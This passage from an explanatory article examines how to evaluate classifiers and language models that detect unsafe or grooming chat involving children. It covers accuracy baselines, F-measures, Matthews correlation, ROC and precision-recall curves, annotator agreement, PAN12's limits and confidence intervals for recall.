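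For accuracy to be a good measure, the two kinds of error should also be about equally bad. A missed grooming conversation lowers accuracy by the same amount as a harmless conversation that a moderator reads unnecessarily, but few people would consider these errors equally serious. Flores and colleagues add that the prevalence should be stable and that the people affected should agree on the trade-off. They think real applications rarely meet these conditions, and chat moderation for children does not seem to meet them either.

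A study that reports accuracy should also report the always-safe score, because an accuracy of 74.04% can look respectable to a reader who doesn't know that the always-safe score is 85.64%. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) describes several papers that proposed a new method less accurate than always predicting the larger class. Readers can easily miss this if the paper doesn't mention how rare the smaller class is.

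A classifier can beat the baseline and still miss most of the items it should flag, because beating the baseline requires only that more than half of its flags be right. In a second case from Collot and colleagues, 200 of 1,000 items belonged to the target class. One classifier raised no false alarms and reached 84% accuracy, four points above the baseline, but it found only 40 of the 200.

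## Which metrics show whether unsafe chat is caught?

Recall alone is not a good replacement for accuracy, because a rule that flags every conversation has a recall of 100% but saves moderators no work. Researchers have therefore proposed metrics that combine recall with a measure of false alarms. These metrics weight false alarms differently relative to unsafe conversations caught, so the choice of metric can determine which model scores best.

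### Three metrics, three winners

The table compares the few-shot runs of three models in the Roblox test with both trivial baselines. The scores are calculated from the confusion matrices in the previous section. All are percentages except the Matthews correlation, which runs from −1 to 1.

| Metric | Phi-4 | gpt-oss-120b | Mistral 7B | Call everything safe | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
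| Accuracy | 80.7 | 74.0 | 43.9 | 85.6 | 14.4 |
| Precision | 35.5 | 31.9 | 18.6 | undefined | 14.4 |
| Recall | 42.2 | 71.4 | 86.4 | 0 | 100 |
| False-positive rate | 12.9 | 25.5 | 63.3 | 0 | 100 |
| F1 | 38.5 | 44.1 | 30.7 | 0 | 25.1 |
| F2 | 40.6 | 57.3 | 50.0 | 0 | 45.6 |
| Balanced accuracy | 64.7 | 73.0 | 61.6 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| Macro-averaged F1 | 63.5 | 63.6 | 41.8 | 46.1 | 12.6 |

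Among the three models, Phi-4 has the best accuracy, Mistral 7B the best recall and gpt-oss-120b the best F1. Christen, Hand and Kirielle warn in *A Review of the F-Measure* that different measures can lead to very different choices, so the measure should match the objective. Kaushik and Hasan did not quite do this. They wanted above all to avoid missing unsafe chat, but chose a model by F1, which gives recall no priority over precision.

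### F1 and F2

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 equals 2 × unsafe caught / (2 × unsafe caught + unsafe missed + safe flagged). It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the smaller of the two. In the invented set from the first section, precision was 28% and recall was 70%. Their ordinary average is 49%, but F1 is 40%.

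F1 avoids the worst fault of accuracy, because a model that calls everything safe scores zero. But a model that flags everything still scores 25.1% in the Roblox test, and Mistral 7B without examples scored only 28.3%. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proved that if a classifier's output carries no information, flagging every item maximises F1. An F1 score therefore means little unless the reader can compare it with the score for flagging everything.

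F1 also ignores the safe conversations that a model correctly passes. *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) counts this as a defect. For chat moderation it is partly a strength, because adding thousands of easy, harmless conversations to the test would not raise a model's F1. But it also makes the score depend on which class the researchers call positive. If they had computed F1 for the safe class, a model that called every conversation safe would have scored 92.3%.

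F2 belongs to the same family. The general formula, which *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016) credits to van Rijsbergen in 1974, has a weight β:

Fβ = (1 + β²) / (β² / recall + 1 / precision)

Setting β to 1 gives F1, and setting it to 2 gives F2. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes F2 as suitable for an application where recall is twice as important as precision. F2 ranks gpt-oss-120b first by a wide margin, but it also gives a detector that flags everything a higher score (45.6%) than Phi-4 (40.6%). Although F2 seems a natural choice for child safety, a developer who tunes a weak model for it may end up with one that flags nearly everything.

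Some statisticians object to all F-measures. *An Interpretable Transformation of the F-Measure* (Hand, Christen and Kirielle, 2020) reports doubts about whether it makes sense to combine two things as different as precision and recall. *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (Powers, 2015) goes further and calls the measure unsuitable for most contexts. The table gives some support to the milder complaint that F1 doesn't show how many unsafe conversations a model misses. A moderator can work out from Phi-4's recall that it missed 166 of 287 unsafe conversations, but not from its F1 of 38.5%.

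### Metrics that count both classes

Balanced accuracy is the plain average of recall and the pass rate:

balanced accuracy = (recall + pass rate) / 2

Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates: the share of unsafe messages flagged and the share of safe messages left unflagged. A classifier that flags every message or none scores exactly 50%, and the score does not change with the prevalence of unsafe chat as long as the two rates stay the same. In Collot and colleagues' example from Meta, balanced accuracy is higher for the classifier that missed fewer violations (80.7% versus 74.6%).

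Balanced accuracy can hide very low precision. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, give an example with 100,001 cases, of which 101 are positive. The classifier catches 100 of them and raises 5,000 false alarms. Its balanced accuracy is 97%, but only 2% of its flags are correct. The classifier still has some use, since a flagged case is about 19 times as likely to be positive as an average one, but a team that had to read every flag would read 50 false alarms for each positive case it found.

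The Matthews correlation coefficient measures how closely the model's labels track the human ones, with all four cells of the confusion matrix in the formula:

MCC = (caught × passed − flagged × missed) / √[(caught + flagged)(caught + missed)(passed + flagged)(passed + missed)]

In the formula for the Matthews correlation, "caught" and "missed" refer to unsafe items, and "flagged" and "passed" to safe ones. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing averages 0. The formula gives 0/0 for a classifier that labels every item unsafe or every item safe, and Chicco and Jurman show why it makes sense to score these as 0. In another of their examples, a classifier correctly identifies 90 of 91 sick patients but none of the 9 healthy ones. Its accuracy is 90% and its F1 is 95%, but its Matthews correlation is −0.03.

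A high Matthews correlation requires good recall, a good pass rate, good precision and reliable "safe" labels, so it is difficult to game. However, it changes with prevalence. Chicco and colleagues compare a classifier with 70% recall and a 70% pass rate on balanced data with another that reaches 80% on both measures when only 5% of cases are positive. The better classifier gets the lower Matthews correlation, 0.3 against 0.4. The coefficient works for ranking models on the same Roblox sample, where it puts gpt-oss-120b first, but it is a poor guide to which of two published studies had the better model.

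*A simple plug-in bagging ensemble based on threshold-moving* defines macro-averaged F1 as the average of two F1 scores, one with the unsafe class as positive and one with the safe class as positive. When safe chat is common, almost any model that rarely flags chat as unsafe gets a high F1 on the safe class, which raises the average. Phi-4 and gpt-oss-120b have nearly the same macro-averaged F1, at 63.5% and 63.6%, although gpt-oss-120b caught 84 more unsafe conversations. Labeling every conversation safe scores 46.1%, which is higher than Mistral 7B's score. Macro-averaged F1 is the least suitable of the combined metrics in the table for showing whether a model catches unsafe chat, and it is also unstable when there are few unsafe cases.

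### What a missed conversation costs

Each of these metrics contains a hidden exchange rate between misses and false alarms. Suppose that someone adjusts gpt-oss-120b so that it catches one more unsafe conversation but also raises some extra false alarms. The score improves only if the number of extra false alarms stays below a certain limit:

| Metric | Extra false alarms that cancel out one extra catch |
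|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 |
| F1 | 3.5 |
| Balanced accuracy | 6.0 |
| F2 | 7.7 |

Under F1 and F2, the number of false alarms that would cancel out the gain from catching one more unsafe conversation depends on how good the model already is. Under balanced accuracy, that number is the ratio of safe to unsafe conversations, so it would be 999 at a prevalence of 0.1%. Most people who report balanced accuracy probably don't intend to accept that many false alarms.

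It is more honest to state the exchange rate openly. If one missed unsafe conversation is as bad as *k* false alarms, the total cost of using a model is:

cost = *k* × unsafe missed + safe flagged

For Phi-4 this is 166*k* + 220, and for gpt-oss-120b it is 82*k* + 437. The two are equal when 84*k* = 217, or *k* = 2.6. The same calculation for each neighbouring pair shows which option is cheapest:

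| Cost of a miss, in false alarms (*k*) | Cheapest option |
|---|---|
| Below 1.8 | Call everything safe |
| 1.8 to 2.6 | Phi-4 |
| 2.6 to 15 | gpt-oss-120b |
| 15 to 16 | Mistral 7B |
| Above 16 | Flag everything |

Four of the other five runs in the study can never be the best choice, however misses and false alarms are weighted, because another run had fewer of both. The fifth, gpt-oss-120b without examples, seems to have had different labels, so its place is uncertain. Saito and Rehmsmeier describe the cost curve, a graph for making this kind of comparison across the whole range of error weights and class probabilities.

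The wide range for gpt-oss-120b is a stronger reason for the researchers' choice than its F1 score. Mistral 7B's higher recall is useful only in a very narrow range, beyond which it is better to read every message.

For grooming, many people would set *k* far above 16. Under this calculation, it is then best to flag every conversation, because none of these models is good enough to justify leaving any unread. A research team might be able to read 2,000 conversations, but Roblox's 6.1 billion daily messages would fill about 122 million blocks of 50 lines, so a platform is limited by how many conversations people can read.

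The ranking can change again if moderators can read only a fixed number of conversations. If they had time for only 341 of the 1,999 in the test, they could read everything Phi-4 flagged and find 121 unsafe ones. They would find about 109 in a random 341 of gpt-oss-120b's flags, about 64 in the same number of Mistral 7B's flags, and about 49 in a random 341 from the whole test. Phi-4 is the best choice at this limit because precision matters most.

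No single value of *k* fits the whole unsafe class either, because the researchers' prompt put mild profanity and grooming under the same label. Catching a swear word may not justify even two false alarms.

### Curves instead of single points

All the metrics so far describe a model at one operating point. A curve shows how the model's performance changes as the threshold moves from flagging nothing to flagging everything. A full curve requires a model that gives each item a score, not just a label, as Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) explain in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*.

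The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate. The area under it, ROC-AUC, is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen unsafe item higher than a randomly chosen safe one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking.

Some papers report a ROC-AUC for models that output only labels. *Immune Centroids Oversampling Method for Binary Classification*, for example, uses the formula (1 + recall − false-positive rate) / 2. This equals balanced accuracy, which measures performance at only one threshold.

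The area under the precision-recall curve is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. If a model scores conversations at random, this area equals the prevalence, because the conversations it flags contain the same share of unsafe ones as the whole set, however many it flags. This random level would be 0.144 in the Roblox test and 0.5 in a test where half the items are unsafe.

A small invented example shows how the two areas differ. A model ranks ten conversations from most to least suspicious, and the two unsafe ones come second and sixth. There are 16 ways to pair an unsafe conversation with a safe one, and the unsafe one ranks higher in 11 of them, so ROC-AUC is 11/16, or 0.69. Precision is 1/2 on reaching the first unsafe conversation and 2/6 on reaching the second, and the average of the two, 0.42, is the usual estimate of the precision-recall area. Now suppose that an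 improved model moves one of the unsafe conversations up a single place:

| Places of the unsafe conversations | ROC-AUC | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd and 6th | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| 1st and 6th | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 2nd and 5th | 0.75 | 0.45 |

An improvement at the top of the ranked list raises the area under the precision-recall curve far more than the same improvement lower down, while ROC-AUC rises by the same amount in both cases.

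### Is the precision-recall area better for rare classes?

Saito and Rehmsmeier argue that ROC plots can mislead when positives are rare. In their simplest example, a classifier catches 60% of positives and correctly passes 60% of negatives in two sets of 20 items. Its precision is 60% in the set with 10 positives, but only 33% in the set with 5. Accuracy, recall and the false-positive rate are the same in both sets, so the classifier's point on a ROC plot is also the same. A precision-recall plot would show the drop in precision. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) gives a more extreme case, in which a model with a ROC-AUC of 0.95 has an average precision of only 0.32.

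Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) argue in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* that the ROC curve describes the classifier itself, whereas the precision-recall curve describes the classifier on one particular dataset. They simulated classifiers of fixed skill on sets of 10,000 items, with positive-to-negative ratios from 1:1 to 1:99, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. The typical ROC-AUC stayed the same at every ratio, while the precision-recall area changed drastically. They also tried to correct the precision-recall area for prevalence by subtracting the random level, dividing by it and rescaling. None of these methods worked, because the size of prevalence's effect depends on the classifier.

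A third position is that rarity is the wrong thing to argue about. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, express the two areas in nearly the same form:

ROC-AUC = 1 − average of FPR(*t*)

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of [FPR(*t*) / flagged share(*t*)]

FPR(*t*) is the false-positive rate at threshold *t*, the flagged share is the fraction of all items that score above *t*, and the averages run over the scores of the unsafe items. Dividing by the flagged share makes false alarms count for more at high thresholds, where the model flags few items. McDermott and colleagues proved that the pattern in the ten-conversation example holds in general. They conclude that the choice of metric should depend on which mistakes matter to the user, regardless of prevalence.

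They also traced how the popular belief spread. Of 424 papers that claimed the area under the precision-recall curve was better than the area under the ROC curve for imbalanced data, 167 cited nothing, and 135 of the rest cited only papers that do not make the claim. The most frequently cited source was a 2006 paper by Davis and Goadrich. *Resolving power* (2023) summarises that paper as showing that each ROC curve corresponds to exactly one precision-recall curve, and that the two areas can rank models differently only if the models' curves cross.

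McDermott and colleagues also raise a fairness problem. Choosing models by precision-recall area tends to favour groups in which positives are more common. In a simulation of two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%, one such procedure made the ranking worse for the 1% group. On real datasets the effect was mild, and the results were mixed where the groups' prevalences were similar. A platform could face the same problem if it used one model for several games or age groups with very different rates of unsafe chat.

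The critics' mathematics is correct, and the rarity of unsafe chat is not by itself a reason to prefer the precision-recall area. Their practical advice is harder to apply to large platforms. McDermott and colleagues recommend ROC-AUC where misses do serious harm, as in cancer screening, assuming that users will then set a low threshold. Misses do serious harm in child safety too, but on a large platform a low threshold would flag more messages than human reviewers could check. At a false-positive rate of 10%, Roblox's chat would produce about ten million false alarms a day. Most of the area under a ROC curve comes from thresholds that no such platform could use.

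### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

One remedy is to measure only the part of the ROC curve where the false-positive rate is low enough to be usable. Richardson and colleagues calculate the area up to a false-positive rate of 10% and rescale it so that random scores still give 0.5. In their simulations, this partial area differed between two classifiers whose full ROC-AUCs were indistinguishable, and it did not change with prevalence.

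A simpler version is to choose a false-positive rate that the platform can accept and report recall at the threshold that produces it. Roblox came close to this format when it reported the change in its voice classifier's recall along with a false-positive rate of 1%. Moderators can understand the result directly, and neither trivial baseline scores well, because flagging everything would exceed the limit and calling everything safe would catch nothing.

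A score measured at a fixed false-alarm rate can still mislead if researchers pick the rate after seeing which one makes their model look best, or if they set the threshold on the same data they use for testing. The threshold also depends on very few items. In the Roblox test, a rate of 1% would allow 17 false alarms, so a handful of unusual conversations could shift the result.

None of the eight Roblox runs had a false-positive rate below 12.9%, so the published scores do not show what the models would catch at a rate of 1%. Kaushik and Hasan could have come closer to that rate, because their four labels allow three cutoffs between safe and unsafe, but they published scores for only one.

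### Why 0.94 on one test may not beat 0.44 on another

In *YouthSafe*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of young people's conversations with AI chatbots and trained a guard model on part of it, starting from the Defensive version of Aegis-Guard. The model reached a precision-recall area of 0.94 and an F1 of 0.88 on the test set. That F1 is twice the best in the Roblox study, 0.44, but the model isn't necessarily twice as good, because each score has to be compared with its random level.

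In the YouthSafe test, 1,852 of the 2,921 snippets (63.4%) are risky, compared with 918 of 3,999 (23.0%) in the real chat logs that the researchers collected. The difference comes from the test's 2,124 synthetic snippets, which another language model wrote to illustrate particular risks. This was a reasonable way to cover rare risks, but it means that a model that scored snippets at random would have an area under the precision-recall curve of about 0.63.

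The table compares some of the published results with that baseline. The Aegis-Guard results are from prompts with the researchers' own risk categories, which improved its F1. The other existing systems used their default categories.

| System | Precision-recall area | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Perspective API | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
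| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| YouthSafe | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

Yu and colleagues tested YouthSafe against existing systems, and only YouthSafe had a higher F1 than flagging everything, by about 0.11. In the Roblox test, gpt-oss-120b beat flagging everything by 0.19. This larger margin doesn't make gpt-oss-120b the better detector, because margins over a baseline are no more comparable across datasets than F1 scores are. But it does mean that the F1 scores of 0.88 and 0.44 don't show which detector is better.

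Measuring a model at a single threshold can understate its ability to detect unsafe chat. Llama Guard 3 caught only 8% of the risky snippets, but its precision-recall area of 0.81 is well above the random level. It tended to rank risky snippets above safe ones, so a lower threshold might have caught many more of them.

Yu and colleagues justify using the area under the precision-recall curve by saying that it focuses on the positive class, which makes it especially informative for imbalanced data. According to *Metrics reloaded*, the usual practice is to make the rare class the positive one. In this test the positive class is risky chat, which is the common class, so even random guessing would produce a high area. The published precision and recall imply that YouthSafe wrongly flagged about 21% of the safe snippets. If it wrongly flagged safe snippets and missed risky ones at the same rates,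 but risky chat were only as common as in the Roblox sample, its precision would be just over 40% instead of 88%.

### What a comparison should report

No combined score can replace the counts behind it. Prevalence, recall and the pass rate together describe a binary result completely, apart from the size of the test. Any single metric discards some of that information, as Chicco and colleagues acknowledge even while recommending the Matthews correlation. Chicco and Jurman (2023) later proposed in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* that it become the standard metric for binary classification, but for unsafe chat, being able to check what a model missed matters more than having a standard score.

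A useful comparison therefore starts with each model's confusion matrix. It also includes the prevalence of unsafe chat in the test set, recall and precision for the unsafe class, and both trivial baselines, so that readers can see whether an F1 of 0.74 is better or worse than flagging everything. Finally, it includes a curve or several operating points, because a platform that has fewer moderators, or weighs missed unsafe chat against false alarms differently, will want a different threshold from the researchers'.

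For the Roblox study, it would have been enough to count how many safe and how many unsafe conversations received each of the four labels, which gives eight numbers per run.

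## Who decides what is unsafe, and how reliable are the labels?

Every count in a confusion matrix depends on labels supplied by people. If an annotator overlooks an unsafe conversation, a model's flagging it counts as a false alarm and missing it counts as correct. The labels can come from researchers, the young people in the chats, or experts in child abuse. Some datasets label a chat only by the website it came from.

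### Researchers, and how to measure their agreement

Kaushik and Hasan report no agreement statistic for the Roblox test set, so readers cannot tell how often its two annotators disagreed before they settled on the final labels. It is also unclear whether both annotators read every conversation, and whether they chose their labels independently before comparing them.

The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which corrects raw agreement for the agreement that would occur by chance:

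κ = (*p*_o − *p*_e) / (1 − *p*_e)

Here *p*_o is the share of items on which two annotators agree. The chance level, *p*_e, is the share on which they would agree if each labeled items at random but kept their own overall rate of "unsafe" labels. Kappa is 1 when the annotators agree on every item and 0 when they agree at the chance level.

Chance agreement is high when one class is rare. If two annotators each labeled 5% of conversations unsafe at random, they would agree on 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5% of them. In the invented examples below, two annotators label 1,000 conversations and disagree on 40. Only the number each annotator calls unsafe changes.

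| Called unsafe by each annotator | Both say unsafe | Both say safe | Raw agreement | Chance level | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 480 | 480 | 96% | 50.0% | 0.92 |
| 150 | 130 | 830 | 96% | 74.5% | 0.84 |
| 50 | 30 | 930 | 96% | 90.5% | 0.58 |
| 30 | 10 | 950 | 96% | 94.2% | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0 | 960 | 96% | 96.1% | −0.02 |

In the last row the annotators agree on 96% of the conversations but not on a single unsafe one.

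Kappa can be low even when annotators are careful, if unsafe conversations are rare. Suppose two annotators work independently and each correctly label 98% of the safe conversations and 98% of the unsafe ones. Their kappa would be 0.92 if half the conversations were unsafe, but only 0.48 if 2% were. This makes kappa values hard to compare between datasets with very different prevalence. A low kappa is still a reason to doubt the labels, because at 2% prevalence, half of the conversations each annotator labels unsafe would actually be safe.

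Agreement figures also help in judging a model's score. Scoring one annotator against the other, as if they were a model, gives an F1 of 87% in the row with 150 unsafe labels, where the prevalence is close to Roblox's, and 60% in the row with 50. The Roblox study has no such figure, so nobody can tell how far gpt-oss-120b's F1 of 44% falls below what a second person would have scored.

### Young people labelling their own messages

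In *Sliding into My DMs*, Razi, Alsoubai and colleagues (2023) had participants label their own conversations. The 150 participants, aged 13 to 21, provided their Instagram data and flagged 326 of their 15,547 private conversations (2.1%) as sexually risky.

The researchers then trained classifiers on these labels. Two did best at judging whole conversations, each with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.88. One was a convolutional neural network, which looks for patterns in short stretches of text, and the other was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The neural network did best on single messages, with an AUC of 0.85.

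If the 0.88 score is a ROC-AUC, the detector could catch 80% of the risky conversations while wrongly flagging 20% of the others. At a prevalence of 2.1%, only about 8% of its flags would then be correct.

*Unfiltered* (2025) reports that participants downloaded their own Instagram data and uploaded it to a secure website, with parental consent if they were minors. They had to be English-speaking US residents who had used the account for at least three months between the ages of 13 and 17 and had exchanged messages with at least 15 people. By mid-2022, the project had gathered over seven million messages from 195 accounts.

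Participants know things an outside annotator cannot tell from the text, such as who the other person was, whether the attention was welcome and what happened afterwards. But grooming works by winning a child's trust, so a child may flag a crude stranger but not an adult who seems to be a friend. Embarrassment could also keep participants from flagging a conversation or donating their messages at all.

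These labels also reflect what participants consider risky, which is different from what a platform's rules prohibit. Two 17-year-olds who enjoy flirting with each other may see nothing risky in it, but the Roblox prompt counts even mild flirting as unsafe. A model could therefore score well against the participants' labels and badly against labels based on a platform's rules, or the reverse.

### Experts, with and without a machine

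Expert labelling is slow. *Protecting Children from Online Exploitation* (Cook, Zilka and colleagues, 2023) studied 24 chat logs in which adults posing as children talked with sex offenders. Two of the researchers, both with a background in forensic psychology, labelled the offenders' 6,771 messages for eleven communication strategies, such as building rapport, testing boundaries and managing the risk of discovery. The labelling took over 600 hours, or more than five minutes per message. At that pace, the 100,000 lines in the Roblox sample would take almost 9,000 hours.

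Labelling everything twice was not feasible, so one expert checked the classifications of 645 messages. For four of the strategies, the average kappa was 0.91 between the two sets of human labels and 0.58 between the model's labels and the human ones. The 0.91 is impressive given that three of those strategies appeared in 5% of messages or fewer, but it may be somewhat too high because the expert checked existing classifications instead of labelling the messages from scratch. The model was a version of RoBERTa, which is much smaller and older than the models in the Roblox test, so 0.58 is a poor guide to what current models could do.

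The researchers then combined the two. Software searched each conversation for the passages most likely to show each strategy, and an expert accepted or rejected its suggestions. Precision averaged about 0.94, comparable to fully manual annotation. Recall was only 0.52 when the expert saw one passage per strategy and 0.63 when the expert saw three, since the expert could not label passages that the software never displayed. Labels made this way are therefore risky as ground truth for measuring recall, because they would omit the harmful passages that software overlooks.

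Cook and colleagues suspected that some of the apparent misses were errors in the original labels. One of them re-examined the cases where the original and assisted labels disagreed, corrected labels where necessary and recalculated the scores. This is reasonable when time is short, but it favours the system under test, because every correction moves a label towards the system's answer and nobody checks the cases where both were wrong.

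### PAN12 and its near-perfect scores

The chat logs in that study came from Perverted Justice, an online watchdog whose adult volunteers posed as children to expose offenders. Its archive also supplied the grooming chats in PAN12, a corpus built for a 2012 competition and still used to train and test many grooming detectors.

PAN12's training set has 66,914 conversations among 97,671 users, of whom 142 (0.15%) are labelled as predators, according to *Conversation Level Constraints on Pedophile Detection in Chat Rooms*, a paper by one of the competing teams. About 3% of the conversations involve a predator. The organisers took some of the other chats from Omegle, a site that connected strangers, so that detectors would have to distinguish grooming from sexual talk between adults.

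PAN's *Sexual Predator Identification 2012* describes a competition in which teams had to identify the predators among the users, and then the lines most typical of predatory behaviour. The best team on the first task scored 0.93 on F0.5, a measure that favours precision. The best score on the second task was 0.48 on F3, which strongly favours recall. The team that won the first task scored 0.0002 on the second. The second task was difficult partly because the organisers gave no guidelines on which lines counted as grooming.

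Language models have since scored close to the maximum at finding predators. *Comparing machine learning models with a focus on tone in grooming chat logs* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta model with one billion parameters. The fine-tuned model reached a precision, recall and F1 of 0.99 both at identifying conversations with a groomer and at identifying the groomers themselves.

The score for groomers is hard to interpret because the researchers also report an accuracy of 0.99. After data cleaning, 394 of the 203,534 authors (0.2%) were groomers. A model with 99% precision and recall on such a small class would make only about eight errors, so its accuracy would round to 1.00. The researchers may have cut off the decimals instead of rounding. They may also have averaged the scores over both classes, weighted by class size, in which case a rule that labeled nobody a groomer would also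 score at least 0.99.

Even if the model does find 99% of the groomers in PAN12, the test may be easy. A support vector machine, an older and much simpler method, trained in about 15 minutes on word frequencies alone and caught 97% of the grooming conversations with 90% precision.

The labels may reflect the source of each chat instead of its content. All the predatory examples come from one website, so a model can score well by recognising anything distinctive about that site, including how the volunteers write. Some of the Omegle chats labelled as safe may contain grooming, and a model that correctly flagged it would score lower on precision.

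The way the researchers split the data may also have helped the model. The 394 groomers took part in 5,753 conversations, about 15 each. For the test on conversations, the researchers put 70% of the data in the training set and the rest in the test set, and they do not mention keeping each groomer's conversations together. If a groomer's conversations were in both sets, the model could have learned that groomer's style in training and recognised it in the test. The test on authors kept the competition's original split.

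The largest doubt is about the decoys. The volunteers could not agree to appear on camera or send pictures, and children would probably have responded differently in other ways too. *Large-scale analysis of grooming in modern social networks* (2020) points out that this could have changed the offenders' language. The archive also lacks offenders who became suspicious and broke off contact, because all the offenders in it were later convicted, according to its administrators.

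*A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification* offers some evidence that the source of the chats matters. The researchers fine-tuned separate models on offenders' chats with real victims, police officers and decoys, and had each model grade short exchanges as moderate, significant or severe risk. The table gives the range of F1 scores across three types of model.

| Chats with | F1, all risk levels | F1, significant risk only |
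|---|---|---|
| Police officers | 0.70–0.71 | 0.46–0.49 |
| Real victims | 0.67–0.68 | 0.39–0.43 |
| Decoys | 0.59–0.60 | 0.26–0.27 |

Decoy chats were the hardest to grade, so we can't assume they are simply an easier version of chats with real victims. But each model graded the kind of chat it had been trained on. A more direct test would train a model on decoy chats and count how many groomers it catches in chats with real victims. A model that scores 0.99 on PAN12 can pick out Perverted Justice's chats from a mixed collection, but until someone runs this test, we won't know how many groomers it would catch in chats with real children.

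### What 60 wrong labels would do

The Roblox annotators worked through about 100,000 lines of noisy chat, so they probably overlooked some unsafe conversations. Suppose that 60 of gpt-oss-120b's 437 false alarms, in the run with examples, were really unsafe. The model would then have caught 265 of 347 unsafe conversations instead of 205 of 287:

- Precision rises from 205/642 = 32% to 265/642 = 41%.
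- Recall rises from 205/287 = 71% to 265/347 = 76%.

If the annotators had mislabelled 3.5% of the 1,712 conversations counted as safe, correcting those labels could raise the model's F1 from 44% to 54%. A small error rate in the safe class has a large effect because the class is so big.

Annotators who overlooked 60 unsafe conversations among the false alarms would probably also have overlooked some among the 1,275 that the model passed. If they missed 24 of these, recall would be back at 71%. If they missed 60, it would fall to 65%, below the published figure. Rechecking only the false alarms would make the model look better than it is. A fairer audit would take a random sample from each of the four cells, hide the model's answers from the relabellers, and weight the results by cell size.

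### When the prompt and the annotators follow different rules

A model and an annotator can both understand a conversation correctly and still label it differently because they apply different policies. In the Roblox study, the models followed the prompt, but the researchers published no written guidelines for the annotators.

The two could easily diverge on mild profanity, which the prompt puts under "Absolutely UNSAFE" even in a harmless context. How often they did is unknown. Kaushik and Hasan later reviewed 40 conversations that the model had flagged for profanity and judged 32 to be unsafe, so they may have been fairly strict about swearing themselves.

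The correct label for a question about age is less clear. The prompt lists asking for someone's age "with suspicious intent" under both "Absolutely UNSAFE" and "Possibly UNSAFE", in the same words. It also lists a single personal question without follow-up under "Possibly SAFE". A model could therefore justify three different labels for the same question about age.

The choice between them could not affect the test scores, because all three count as unsafe. But human reviewers saw only conversations labeled "Absolutely UNSAFE", so which of two identical lines in the prompt the model applied could determine whether they saw a suspicious question about age.

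Policy disagreements and label errors look the same in a confusion matrix, but correcting them has different effects. The table shows the same 60 false alarms with only the explanation changed.

| Explanation for the 60 false alarms | Correction | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model misjudged safe conversations | None | 32% | 71% | 44% |
| The annotators overlooked unsafe chat | Relabel the conversations as unsafe | 41% | 76% | 54% |
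| The prompt was stricter than the intended policy | Reword the prompt so that the model passes them | 35% | 71% | 47% |

The last row assumes that rewording the prompt would change nothing else, which is optimistic.

Researchers could separate these explanations by having annotators label a few hundred conversations twice, once under the intended policy and once following the prompt literally. Differences between the two sets of labels would show where the prompt departs from the policy. Where the model's answers differ from the literal labels, the cause would mostly be model error, except when the prompt is too ambiguous for people to apply consistently.

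## How certain is recall measured on few unsafe cases?

Even if every label in the Roblox test were correct, the chosen model's recall of 71.43% would depend partly on which unsafe conversations happened to be among the 2,000 drawn at random, because some are easier to catch than others. Recall is calculated only from the unsafe conversations, so its uncertainty depends on their number, 287, and not on the size of the test. Adding 10,000 safe conversations would make the estimate of the false alarm rate more precise but would not improve the estimate of recall.

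### The Wilson interval

A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If researchers repeated the sampling many times and calculated the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true recall.

The textbook 95% confidence interval for recall is *p* ± 1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*], where *p* is the measured recall and *n* is the number of unsafe items. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many observations roughly follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. For a model that catches 6 of 8 unsafe items, the upper end of the interval is 105%, which is impossible for recall. For a model that catches 3 of 3, the interval is the single value 100%, even though three items are too few to show that the model never misses.

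The Wilson interval, from 1927, avoids both faults:

centre = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

half-width = *z* × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. The table works through two cases.

| | 205 of 287 caught | 3 of 3 caught |
|---|---|---|
| Measured recall | 71.4% | 100% |
| Centre | 71.1% | 71.9% |
| Half-width | 5.2 points | 28.1 points |
| Interval | 66% to 76% | 44% to 100% |

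The formula shifts the centre of the interval towards 50%, slightly when there are many unsafe items and strongly when there are few. With only three items, the choice of method also matters. The more conservative Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 29% to 100% when all three are detected.

Halving the width of the interval around recall takes about four times as many unsafe items. The false-positive rate in the Roblox test is more certain than the recall because it is based on 1,712 safe conversations, which give an interval of roughly 24% to 28%.

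The range of 66% to 76% is probably too narrow. The formula assumes the conversations are independent, but they came from continuous recordings, so one long argument or one persistent user could account for several unsafe blocks. The range also does not reflect labelling errors, which can shift recall by several percentage points.

### Comparing two models on the same conversations

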